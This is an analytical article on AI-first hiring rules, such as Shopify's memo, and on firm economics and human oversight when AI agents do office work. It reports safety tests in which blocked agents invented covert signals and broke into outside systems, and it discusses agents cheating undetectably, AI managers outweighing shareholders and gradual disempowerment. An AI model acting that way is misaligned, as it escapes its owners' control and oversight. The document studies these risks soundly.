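# Firm boundaries and human oversight when AI agents are the default workforce

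## AI-first hiring rules and the economics of the firm

An AI-first hiring rule is a company rule that assigns work to artificial intelligence (AI) unless a manager shows that it needs a person. Technology companies began announcing such rules in 2025, when AI agents were becoming usable for office work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Besides producing output, employees notice when something is wrong and answer for what they did, and over the years some become able to judge everyone else's work. Economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers now argue about whether a company loses these contributions when agents become its default workforce, and whether such losses across many companies could add up to a loss of human control. Much of this argument draws on an older theory of why companies exist.

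Shopify, a Canadian company that sells software for running online shops, made the AI-first hiring rule famous. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, sent the rule to staff in a memo on 20 March 2025, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job*, and later posted the memo on X because, he said, it was already leaking. Most of the memo is exhortation, but it also requires teams that want more people or a bigger budget to first demonstrate "why they cannot get what they want done using AI". Lütke also asked managers to picture their area with autonomous agents already on the team, which he said could lead to "really fun discussions and projects".

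The same memo said Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. Lütke's reason was that using AI well is a skill, and many people give up when their first prompt does not produce what they wanted. More than a year and a half later, he said the review question had never counted (Dobler, 2026, *Tobi Lütke*). Employees reading the memo in 2025 had no way to know that, and a question people believe will count can change their behavior about as much as one that does.

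Shopify's workforce was already shrinking when the rule arrived. It fell from 11,600 employees in 2022 to 8,300 in 2023 and 8,100 at the end of 2024, while the company grew by at least 21% a year, according to *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* by the market research firm Forrester. Shopify's finance chief, Jeff Hoffmeister, had told investors in March 2025 that the company could "keep headcount relatively flat", although expensive AI engineers might still push up the pay bill, according to Computing's *Shopify CEO to employees*. The squeeze on hiring therefore began before the memo, which added a new argument that managers had to win before they could hire.

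### Moving the burden of proof

In an ordinary budget round, a manager who wants a new post has to argue that the work is worth a salary. Lütke's rule also requires the manager to show that AI cannot do the work. This shift in the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence either way. Suppose nobody knows whether an agent can handle a certain kind of customer complaint. A manager with a decent case could have got the post before the rule, but now the request fails and the complaints go to an agent or pile up.

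Any rule for doubtful cases will sometimes lead a company to pay a person for work that an agent would have done well enough, and sometimes to give an agent work that needed a person. Putting the burden of proof on those who want to hire makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. That can be sensible, because people who dislike a new tool tend to find reasons why it won't work for them. Lütke wrote that his earlier invitation to "tinker" with AI had been "too much of a suggestion". The rule looks worse where misplaced automation takes a long time to notice, or where the people who could have reversed it have left by then.

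Forrester objected to the rule on the grounds that "You can't prove a negative." Showing a financial case for generative AI was hard enough, its analyst wrote, and showing that no such case exists is harder. Taken literally, this is too strong. A manager could give an agent fifty real tasks, count the failures and report the result, and most people would accept that as a demonstration of something. But it would show only that one agent, with one set of instructions, failed in one particular month. Someone can always reply that a better prompt would have worked, or that the next model will. Lütke's remark about people who give up after one prompt suggests a similar reply. The manager's colleagues are also filling in a questionnaire about how well she uses AI, so an honest report that it failed can look like an admission that she uses it badly.

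The memo sets no sample size, acceptable error rate or judge for the demonstration. A rule that specified these would turn the unprovable negative into an ordinary empirical claim about what AI could do on a given date. *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can't do jobs* (Nolan, 2025) described Shopify as a company that would hire only where staff could "prove" AI unable to do the work, a stricter standard than Lütke's "demonstrate why".

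Forrester also thought that the promise of agents lay mostly in the future, but that view is now out of date. By September 2026, about half of Shopify's code submissions came automatically from conversations in the company's chat system, Lütke said in a podcast interview covered by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *电商巨头：绝大部分企业都用错了AI*. Better agents do not resolve the logical objection, however, and in one respect they strengthen it, because the faster models improve, the less a failed trial in March shows about what they can do in June.

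Another weakness of the rule is the word "cannot", which makes the decision depend only on whether AI is able to do a job. An agent may be able to do the job and still be the more expensive option once the company counts the checking and the mistakes. A company would want to know which arrangement costs less in total, a comparison that economists of the firm have been refining since the 1930s.

### Why companies give orders

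In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms need managers if prices can coordinate production. Economists of his day described an economy in which prices rise where something is scarce, and labour and materials move there without anyone's direction. But inside a company, a workman moves from one department to another "because he is ordered to do so".

Coase's answer was that using the market costs something. A buyer has to find out what the prices are and then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves on negotiation, but the buyer cannot say today which of several services he will want in a year. Economists now call these transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding, agreeing, monitoring and enforcing an exchange, apart from the cost of the work itself. Employment reduces them by replacing many contracts with one, in which the worker agrees, for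 pay, to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. For Coase, the essence of such a contract was that it "should only state the limits to the powers of the entrepreneur", so the employer can settle the details later, when he knows what they should be. Coase expected this flexibility to matter more for labour than for goods, since someone buying goods can specify the main points in advance.

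Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modeled the same contrast between a sales contract and an employment contract to work out when a rational person would prefer employment and how much authority the employer should have. In this model, the worker lets the boss choose the worker's actions from a given set, which Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". The bargain allows the worker to refuse orders outside that area, so there is a person to enforce the limit.

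Coase also asked why, if organising work internally saves money, the whole economy isn't one big firm. His answer was that managers make more mistakes, and coordination gets more expensive, as a firm takes on more. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs the same as buying it outside. This point is the firm boundary, which separates work a company does under its own authority from work it buys from others. New technology can move the boundary in either direction. Coase's example was the telephone, which makes it cheaper both to manage people at a distance and to deal with outside suppliers. Its effect on firm size depends on which cost falls further, and the same is true of AI agents.

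Williamson (2009) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that for some decades economists could always explain what they observed by finding some transaction cost after the fact. His remedy for this problem was to say in advance which transactions go wrong under which arrangement, starting from two assumptions about people. The first is bounded rationality, meaning that people try to act sensibly but have limited foresight, so every complex contract leaves things out. The second is opportunism, meaning that some people will exploit those gaps when the stakes are high enough.

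Neither does much damage while both sides can walk away. They become trapped through asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one particular relationship. The investment can be a machine, a site, or what a person learns on the job. A company may choose among twenty bidders for a service in January, but by December only the winner knows the company's systems, and the two sides are stuck with each other. Williamson predicted that generic work goes to the market, while work that depends on specific investments and is often disrupted by unforeseen events moves inside a firm, where a common boss can settle disputes without a court. Researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006, and by his account the results broadly supported it.

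Williamson insisted that a transaction cost, however large, matters only if it differs between the alternatives. The Shopify test is odd by that standard because it covers only one alternative. It also leaves out the learning that makes an employee of three years worth more to the company than a stranger with the same qualifications.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out that this theory did not explain why an independent supplier who behaves opportunistically would behave any better after his customer buys his company and makes him an employee. He is just as self-interested as before, so the change in ownership must alter something else, which the theory had not identified.

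Grossman and Hart start from the incomplete contract, which does not say what should happen in every case. Parties can write down some specific rights, but listing them all would cost too much. The owner of the asset holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their simplest example, a publisher has contracted with a printer for a certain number of copies. The book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants more. The contract does not cover a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print one.

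*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) uses the example of a power plant beside a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, which nobody had thought to specify. Ashy coal costs the mine less to dig but costs the plant more to burn, and the mine can charge heavily for switching to cleaner coal because the plant has no other mine nearby. The plant could have protected itself by buying the mine at the start. It could then order clean coal and replace a mine manager who refused. But the purchase would also take control away from the manager. If she had an idea for running the mine better, her new boss could veto it or take part of the benefit, so she would have less reason to look for one.

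In practice, ownership lets someone exclude people. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) distinguish a firm's owner, who can dismiss workers one at a time, from its customer, who can only stop dealing with the whole firm. They use an example to show that this power affects which skills people learn. A chef on a yacht can learn a skill at a cost to himself of 100. The skill will be worth 240 to a tycoon who hires the yacht and nothing to anyone else.

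If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to share the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. He can expect a third, 80, which is less than he would spend on learning, so he does not learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and drops out of the bargaining. The chef then expects half, 120, so he learns, even though his talent is the same and only the yacht's owner has changed.

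In an article on Hart's Nobel Prize, VoxEU reported that he had since largely stopped using the theory in his own work because of an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They argued, roughly, that parties who can foresee what an outcome will be worth to them can often design a contract around events they cannot describe. This is a serious objection to the theory's formal foundations, but the question of who decides when a contract doesn't cover a situation remains, and it is the one that matters for agents.

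*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. A boss who knows much less than her subordinate does best to approve his proposal, since she might pick something worse on her own. If she supervises too many things, she will know little about each and approve a fair number of projects she would have rejected with more time. She keeps her formal authority but loses some real authority to her subordinate. Aghion and Tirole show this in a formal model, which becomes important once the subordinate can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them.

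### When the worker is software

All of these theories assume that the worker is a person, whom the employer cannot own. An AI agent does have an owner, but it is usually not the company using it. The company licenses the agent from a supplier, runs as many copies as it will pay for, and directs them with written instructions. A hiring rule that sends work to a rented agent is therefore also a decision about the firm's boundary. The work still appears to happen inside the company, in its own files and chat channels, but the supplier now has part of the control over it.

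A company that licenses an AI agent has no employment contract with it. Under agency law, the law of people who act on behalf of others, the agent agrees to act under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on the standard American definition, which requires both sides to consent, and points out that software gives no such agreement. Simon's area of acceptance therefore has no real counterpart here. Models do refuse some requests, but those limits come from the developer's training and not from a bargain with the company that uses them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to fill the gap with an "Agent Workforce Mandate", a machine-readable record of what an agent may do, to whom it must escalate, and how to shut it down. The people responsible for the agent would sign the mandate, and the agent would not be a party to it. There is no evidence yet that the mandate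 works in a company, but it is a useful list of what employment contracts were already doing unnoticed.

Much of what holds a company together isn't written in any contract. People keep informal promises because they expect to go on working with each other, an arrangement economists call a relational contract. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that such arrangements are fragile and that having more agents inside firms may make them more so. Agents have no prospect of promotion to motivate them, and whether developers can give them a grasp of unwritten norms comparable to people's is an open research question.

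The effect on opportunism is less clear. In their classic 1976 analysis, Jensen and Meckling identified three costs of delegation: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the residual loss from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have chosen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this analysis to software and concludes that an artificial agent's decisions still diverge from the principal's, even though the agent has no interests of its own, the usual reason for divergence. A company that gives an agent wider powers spends less on monitoring but loses more to error.

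The premise about interests is debatable. 华尔街见闻 reported that in the September interview, Lütke himself brought up safety tests at OpenAI in which agents, blocked in a task, invented covert signals and broke into outside systems to finish it. Even if that behavior doesn't count as an interest, the company would still bear the loss.

Asset specificity also arises when a company builds its routines around one supplier's agent, because that investment may be worth little with another's. The supplier decides when to change the model, when to withdraw it and what to charge, and the customer's contract will not cover every case. Hart and Moore's point about dismissal applies almost exactly, since the customer can drop the supplier but cannot remove only the part of the model that keeps misreading invoices. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, keeps more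 control over these decisions but takes on more of the upkeep.

Disputes over who controls an agent can also involve a third party, the platform where it acts. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the reasoning of Grossman, Hart and Moore to whether the user or the platform may let an agent act inside the user's account, and how the answer changes what each will invest.

Ten copies of one AI agent are more likely than ten employees to misunderstand an instruction in the same way, and some of the employees will ask what it means. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility that agents also make kinds of errors that people do not. If so, a reviewer whose experience comes from correcting people may look for mistakes in the wrong places.

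### A comparison with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a team needs a year's worth of work done. Hiring a person costs 100, but by the end of the year that person has learned things worth 25 to the firm, so the net cost is 75. An agent costs 15 to run, plus 30 for people to check its output and 35 for the errors they miss. The checking and error figures include only costs beyond those a person's work would involve.

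| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the budget | 100 | 15 |
| Extra checking | 0 | 30 |
| Extra missed errors | 0 | 35 |
| Value of training left with the firm | −25 | 0 |
| Full cost | 75 | 80 |

The person is slightly cheaper overall, but the budget shows 100 for the person and 15 for the agent. If the hiring rule is whether AI can do the work, the agent plainly qualifies, and the manager loses the argument for hiring a person before anyone considers the second row.

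The 30 for checking is what *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) calls verification cost, the cost of finding out whether work is correct, complete, defensible and fit to use. It is often overlooked because it takes the form of other people's time. Lütke now complains about this himself. *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone else* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports his view that employees produce more with AI, but of such poor quality that colleagues spend extra time repairing it. In his example, someone has AI write code, says it is fine without reading it, and passes it to a colleague, who finds that all of it is wrong. The sender's output has gone up, but the extra work falls on a reviewer who did not request headcount and whom the hiring rule did not require anyone to consult.

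The cost of missed errors is overlooked for a different reason, which is that it arrives late. A team can cut its spending on checking from 30 to 10 and report an immediate saving. If the cost of missed errors then grows from 35 to 60, the agent's full cost has risen from 80 to 85, but the increase may not appear until a year later, as a refund or a lawsuit in another department's accounts.

Training is the hardest of the three to see because accounts don't record a benefit that never appears. It is also where a company's interest can differ from everyone else's. Suppose that half of all trainees leave before the firm gets any use from what they learned. The expected value of training falls from 25 to 12.5, so the person now costs 87.5 and the agent costs 80. A firm that counted everything correctly would choose the agent. Other employers would then never get the skills that departing trainees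 would have brought them, and the firm has no reason to take that loss into account.

Lütke does seem to have noticed that junior staff need a new way to learn from senior colleagues. Shopify's internal AI, River, works only in public channels, and he told his interviewer that this lets junior staff watch how senior colleagues use it, much as they once learned by sitting nearby. This is a thoughtful measure, but it isn't connected to the headcount rule, whose test still leaves out the value of training a person.

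Small changes in the figures can reverse the result in the agent's favour. If the running cost falls from 15 to 5, the agent comes out at 70 and is the better choice. It is also the better choice if the checkers find a way to do the same job for 20. So the example does not show that companies should generally hire people. The full comparison and the crude one will agree in many cases, but a manager who is allowed to present only the crude one cannot tell which cases those are. The table also leaves out the cost of depending on a supplier, which would be hard to estimate until the supplier took advantage of that dependence.

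A company could keep agents as the default but let managers justify hiring a person by showing that an agent would cost more in total. Lütke's memo can be read to allow this. The company would need figures for the costs of checking, errors and training, which few companies collect.

The debate includes four views of where AI-first hiring leads. The first is that agents cut coordination costs and owners stay in charge. The second is that people remain because someone has to be responsible for the work. The third is that checking cannot keep pace with output. The fourth is that competition removes human control in small steps, a process known as gradual disempowerment. These views differ on whether owners who hold the residual control rights also keep real authority, whether responsibility for work can pass to a supplier or a machine, whether verification gets cheaper as fast as production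 does, and whether a firm that pays for human control can survive against rivals that don't.

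## The view that agents cut coordination costs and owners stay in charge

Optimists about agent workforces think software can take over much of the managing that, in Coase's account, limits how large a firm can grow. They expect this to make coordination cheaper while the owner still directs the work. Lower coordination costs don't guarantee that the owner stays in charge, however, because a company can run smoothly without its owner having much say in what it does.

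### An easily directed workforce

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google managed by many copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The real Pichai cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, so he learns about their work through reports and dashboards. The copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer, with "everything flowing from a single coherent vision". Patel assumes future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. Much of the argument also applies to weaker systems.

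Most people would rather not work, so employers watch them or pay them in ways that reward effort. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that developers could design agents' rewards to prevent shirking, which would make such monitoring unnecessary. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, adds that agents do not defend their status or form coalitions, and that a company can copy, reset or redeploy them with few social consequences. The company can also log every prompt, tool call and handoff. A manager who wants to know why a refund went out could read the record instead of relying on what people remember and are willing to admit.

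Agents also make it easier for owners to change how a company works. A company that revises its refund policy normally has to retrain its staff and then find out who is still following the old one. With agents, it edits one set of instructions and every copy receives the new version. If an agent performs poorly, the owner can replace it without a notice period.

These advantages could reduce a problem that Williamson used in 1967 to explain why large firms are hard to run. In his model, which *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) revisits, each layer of a hierarchy passes on only part of what the top intended, and the losses multiply. If every layer passes on 90%, five layers deliver 59%. If agents raised the figure to 98%, five layers would deliver 90%. The head of a large firm would then gain what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because more of what she decided would be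 carried out.

### Cheaper markets

Agents could also make it easier to buy work from outside the firm. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that much of the cost of using a market is the human time spent comparing prices, negotiating and checking compliance, and that agents could do these tasks very cheaply. An agent can collect many quotes at once, and it can keep negotiating for months because its time isn't needed for other work. In one of their examples, agents begin negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026.

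Once agents do these tasks well, Shahidi and colleagues expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. They do not say which way the firm boundary will move. As with Coase's telephone, that depends on whether the cost of using the market or the cost of managing work in-house falls further. Suppose a company can translate its manuals in-house for 100, plus 20 for managing the work, or buy translations for 90, plus 40 for finding suppliers, agreeing terms and making sure they deliver. The company does the work itself, because that costs 120 and buying costs 130. If agents halve the cost of dealing with suppliers, buying costs 110 and the company should buy. But if agents also cut the cost of managing the work in-house from 20 to 5, doing it in-house costs 105 and the company should keep doing so.

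The savings depend on whether an agent knows what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a home with buying one. A seller mostly has to weigh price against speed, which she can explain in a sentence. A buyer may care about dozens of things, including some she could not list, and the agent may misread those she does list. Companies face the buyer's problem whenever they commission work whose quality is hard to describe. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funder, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs and envisions agents as "our faithful representatives", which assumes that this problem has been solved.

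Agents can also congest a market by making it easy to act. If everyone's agent sends out customized job applications, employers spend more on screening and may still choose worse. Sellers may respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making search easier, but Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely failed to happen. So easier searches and applications do not necessarily lower the total cost of using the market.

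### Whether firms grow or shrink

The argument that agents will make firms larger starts with the old limits on growth, which seem to come from people. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, people can communicate only so fast, and they know more than they can tell. Software agents can exchange information almost instantly. A firm can also use the data from an agent's work to improve that agent, then copy the improvement to all its others. If this keeps lowering the cost of each additional unit of output, the largest producer has an advantage that grows with its size.

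Firms might also become broader. Learning one trade may make it easier for an agent to learn another, and lower coordination costs make it easier to combine unrelated skills in one firm. *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) models how this could happen suddenly. In the model, each firm holds scarce capabilities that make it competitive in various markets. Firms can merge, spin off parts of themselves or acquire capabilities that no firm holds, and an industry is stable when none of these moves is profitable. As markets come to value more of the same capabilities, the limits on the size of the largest firm jump.

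One can picture the jump by treating each shared capability as a link between markets. The first few links join only pairs, but a few more can connect most of the markets. Chen and colleagues built the model to explain internet conglomerates. *An Economy of AI Agents*, which Koh co-wrote, extends it to AI and describes a sudden change from many specialized firms to a few large ones active in a vast range of industries. It also cautions that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

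Klein and Wieczorek instead expect smaller firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine, law and software. They accept that agents make large hierarchies easier to control, but say that Williamson's model treats a firm's knowledge as fixed. In these fields, a large firm has to keep rewriting its procedures and tools, while a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. They still predict larger firms in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing.

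Klein and Wieczorek's model divides coordination costs into integration, verification and governance. Governance costs grow with the number of tasks under any arrangement, so they do not affect the choice between arrangements. Integration means maintaining the connections between providers of work. If every provider needs its own connection to every other, 10 providers need 45 connections and 100 need 4,950. If all of them connect to one shared protocol, 100 providers need only 100 connections. Klein and Wieczorek call the result an hourglass, with a personalized interface for users at the top, a thin protocol in the middle and a market of specialized agents at the bottom.

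The outcome then depends on verification. In the model, checking a task that involves k providers costs bk^γ + dqk², where b and d are unit costs and q is the share of providers whose outputs have to agree. The first term covers checks on each provider's output separately. If the company can reuse its tests, γ is below 1 and this term grows more slowly than k. The second term covers checks that the outputs are consistent with each other. With the invented values γ = 0.5, q = 0.1 and unit costs of 1, going from 4 providers to 16 raises the cost of checking about eightfold, from 3.6 to 29.6.

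Klein and Wieczorek say that the hourglass loses its advantage if q rises in step with the number of providers, but in this example the squared term came to dominate even though q stayed at 0.1. Reusable tests keep the verification workload low only while tasks involve few providers or hardly any of the outputs have to agree. The model does exclude some of the worst cases, such as core financial ledgers and safety-critical control systems.

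Companies could test the theory's two predictions with their own engineering records. Adding a provider should cost about the same however many a company already uses, and the coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as the number of providers grows. So far Klein and Wieczorek offer only anecdotes, such as the ease of connecting new tools through a shared protocol, and they assume that γ is below 1 without deriving it. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business. At one point they call the hourglass "economically inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with the many conditions their argument depends on.

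*Going Headless?* (2026) applies a more modest version of the idea to companies that sell AI products for fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. Customers used to buy a finished bundle because assembling parts from several providers was too much trouble. If agents can assemble the parts, customers will pay mainly for those that remain hard to assemble.

Much of the disagreement about firm size is about how hard it is for a large firm to update itself. Patel assumes that copies share what they learn almost perfectly, so a firm would need to learn each lesson only once. Klein and Wieczorek assume that old systems and dependencies between departments would still slow a large firm down. Today's companies look more like the firms Klein and Wieczorek describe, but mostly because people and decades-old software run them, so a company that started with agents might not have this problem.

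Smaller firms might not leave more owners in charge. Klein and Wieczorek expect many specialists and a few massive orchestrators, the companies that route work between the specialists. If an orchestrator also controls identity, reputation or prices, it becomes a gatekeeper. The owner of a ten-person firm might then have complete authority over her agents but very little say in the terms on which they get work.

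### The cost of passing work between agents

Agents can send each other information almost instantly, but the receiving agent must still be able to use it. Liu calls the cost of making the information usable the contextual transaction cost. It includes computing time, details lost in summaries, gradual changes of meaning, and the checks and permissions that each handoff requires. Suppose one agent reads a contract and tells the next that the termination clause is standard. If it leaves out its doubt about one sentence, the next agent may treat the matter as settled.

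Liu simulated 8,000 office tasks under seven arrangements and found that copying human organizations often lowered the chance of success. Compared with a single agent, a committee that debated in free text lowered it by 24 percentage points, and a managerial hierarchy lowered it by 12. A record shared by all the agents raised it by 19 points, and a coordinator that picked a suitable arrangement for each task raised it by 23. The simulation's rules penalized handoffs more heavily for ambiguous and closely connected tasks, so these figures mostly reflect Liu's assumptions.

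Liu also ran real models on software repair, legal review, research summaries and questions about long documents. The results for commercial models come from twelve runs of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Quality score | Handoffs per run | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.0 | 0 | 81.4 |
| Pipeline of agents | 89.0 | 3 | 39.9 |
| Shared record | 94.1 | 4 | 45.1 |
| Arrangement chosen for each task | 92.6 | 2.75 | 53.6 |

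The efficiency score penalizes handoffs, so the single agent was likely to win on it. The quality scores are more informative, and the best team scored about two points higher on them than one agent did. Small models from 2025 already scored above 90 on these tasks, which left little room for teamwork to help.

In a larger experiment, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and computing budget. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that divided easily into parts, but up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depended on the one before. Team members had to condense what they knew into messages, and the fixed budget left each with less computing power. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than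 about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds for stronger models, teams will be worth using less often as agents improve.

Kim and colleagues also found that agents amplified errors 17.2-fold when they worked independently, but 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked their work. Some form of hierarchy is therefore useful even when all the workers are software. But the coordinator was itself an agent, so a machine held the authority that a common boss has in Williamson's theory.

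Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied team size more directly, using between 1 and 32 agents to build the same web applications. The number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) used per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues treat this as the point where coordination starts to outweigh the benefits of working in parallel. But total token use rose with team size throughout, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. Token counts also don't measure quality or speed, which are the usual reasons for using a team.

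Together, these experiments are evidence against the idea that communication between agents is practically free. They do not show where the limit on an agent-run firm would be, because they all used small teams on short tasks. Better shared records or protocols could also move that limit considerably.

### What the owner can see and change

Designing an agent not to shirk requires some control over its goals. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares the goals that developers set in training to incomplete contracts, and concludes that with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". An agent that works tirelessly toward a slightly wrong goal can do more damage than an idle employee. Agents may also find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. Other agents might be better at catching them, but the owner would then depend on one group of agents to report on another.

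The logs are an advantage, but a reader has to know what the agent should have done to interpret them. Klein and Wieczorek point out that most company processes exist only in people's memories, in their habits at the computer and in exceptions that nobody wrote down. Someone reading a log may see that an agent cut off a customer who had not paid, but will not learn from it that the accounts team always used to phone first.

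Copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors do not cancel out the way some of a hundred clerks' overpayments and underpayments would. An agent that misreads a certain date format will misread it on every invoice that uses it, and copies at other companies may do the same. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that such shared mistakes could make the whole economy more fragile. It cites as a precedent the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

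Adding more copies as reviewers may not help, because they are likely to miss the same things. Liu suggests that five agents with the same model, instructions and sources may offer less variety than two with different models and independent evidence. A company could therefore have a different model check the work, but it would then have to manage disagreements between the models and would lose some of the single vision that makes Patel's firm easy to direct.

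Owners may also delegate more as agents improve. An instruction to make $1 million leaves almost everything for the agent to decide, unlike an instruction to answer a customer's email. *An Economy of AI Agents* uses the $1 million instruction as its example of where the technology is heading, and says it is unclear how reliably users will be able to limit what an agent does with it. Owners can still replace the agent, within whatever the supplier offers, but they first have to notice that something has gone wrong.

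Patel concedes much of this in a footnote. The copies inside the firm may have no conflicts with each other, but he expects a worse conflict between the AI managers, who "suddenly know everything", and the shareholders, who know "roughly nothing". The shareholders would still hold the residual control rights and could dismiss the board, but they would be like Aghion and Tirole's poorly informed boss, approving whatever the managers send them. A hierarchy that delivers 90% of its orders instead of 59% gives more power to whoever writes the orders, which in Patel's firm is the AI chief executive.

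One safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Zhong in which a chain of decision-makers can each correct an error or introduce a new one. The model covers cases where the right action is known. In the best order, the decision-maker with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced goes last. In 2025 that was likely to be a person, but better agents could reverse the order or remove people from the chain. An owner who still wanted a person to decide would then need a reason other than accuracy, because more errors would remain.

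## The view that responsibility keeps people in place

A company might keep a person in charge of a decision even after agents make fewer mistakes than she does, because somebody has to answer for the result. Even if the software improves, a client who loses money through a bad audit still wants an explanation, and perhaps compensation, from an auditor who could lose her license. Agents could therefore take over most of the tasks in an office while the people responsible for the work stay.

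Hydari and Muzaffar develop this idea into a theory. They distinguish between whether a draft or analysis is useful and whether someone can act on it and defend that action later. A general-purpose model may supply an analysis but nothing to help defend it. They write that an audit conclusion has no value at all if documents cannot support it.

More capable agents could even make responsibility more valuable. If every competitor can get nearly the same draft from a model, customers will not pay much for it. Profit then goes to whoever controls the evidence trail, the review process and the right to sign, which Hydari and Muzaffar call accountability assets.

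### Two boundaries

The interface boundary is where a user starts a task and where software decides which service will do it. The accountability boundary is where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off lie. The two used to be in the same place, since an auditor would open one program and both work and sign off in it. Now she can type her request into a general-purpose agent that calls the audit program in the background. The interface has moved to the agent's supplier, but her firm is still responsible for the audit.

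Whether the accountability boundary can move too depends partly on how much effort it takes to check the work. It also depends on how far contracts, professional rules or everyday practice allow one organization to pass responsibility to another. Responsibility can stay where it was even when the work is easy to check. For example, a lawyer who has confirmed every citation in a brief is still responsible for filing it.

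When work is easy to check and responsibility for it can be transferred, Hydari and Muzaffar predict a component strategy, in which companies buy and sell the work as a service that any agent can call. When work is hard to check or responsibility for it cannot be transferred, they predict an integrated strategy, in which one organization keeps control of the evidence, review and sign-off. Many products combine both kinds of work, and they predict that companies will use a dual-track strategy for these, selling the first kind separately.

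| Work | Cost of checking | Can responsibility move? | Predicted strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | Low | Yes | Component |
| Finding legal sources | Low | Yes | Component |
| Audit evidence and sign-off | High | Hardly | Integrated |
| Clinical decision support | High | Hardly | Integrated |
| Legal drafts and filed opinions | Low to moderate for drafts, high for filings | Not for filings | Dual-track |
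| Supplier risk scores and approvals | Moderate for scores, high for approvals | Not for approvals | Dual-track |

The first of the theory's seven propositions follows Coase's reasoning and predicts that companies will buy more components as agents make outside services cheaper to find and combine. This effect is weaker when verification is expensive or responsibility cannot be transferred. Organizations also keep the accountability boundary more firmly in place when an AI tool and its review process are of little use without each other.

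The other propositions concern who gains and who loses. Accountability assets matter more for profit when competitors can easily copy the AI tool. If an agent's supplier sees what users ask for and which answers they accept, it can use that knowledge to replace the specialist services the agent relies on. A company that treats work as a component when it should have kept control of it will build up a hidden burden of unmanaged rules.

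### Extracting invoices and signing an audit

Suppose a company has an agent read the date, supplier and amount from 10,000 invoices. A clerk can check the agent's entries for 200 of them against the originals, and if two are wrong, the error rate is probably around 1%. Software can also reject any invoice whose lines do not add up to its total. If the provider has guaranteed a level of accuracy, the customer can make the provider redo the work. The provider's main worry is that several competitors can do the same job.

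An audit firm might use those same invoices to decide whether a client's accounts are reliable. It has no original to check that conclusion against, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether a discrepancy is material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. American audit standards require documentation that shows a reviewer how the evidence supports the conclusion. The firm cannot pass its sign-off to a software supplier.

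Hydari and Muzaffar therefore expect audit firms to keep the audit conclusion in-house, even though agents can fetch the invoices, flag anomalies and draft the working papers. A firm can buy data extraction from outside suppliers as long as it controls the record of what the agent did and who reviewed it. That record has to cover the agent's steps as well as its answer, because the steps can vary between runs of the same request.

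This is a good explanation of why the audit firm stays responsible, but it does not establish how many people the firm needs. A partner who works 1,600 hours a year and signs 20 audits can give each one 80 hours. If agents do enough of the preparation for her to sign 200, she has eight hours for each. A person still signs every opinion and the accountability boundary has not moved, but most of her staff may be gone. Responsibility protects their jobs only if signing an audit properly requires human work that agents cannot replace.

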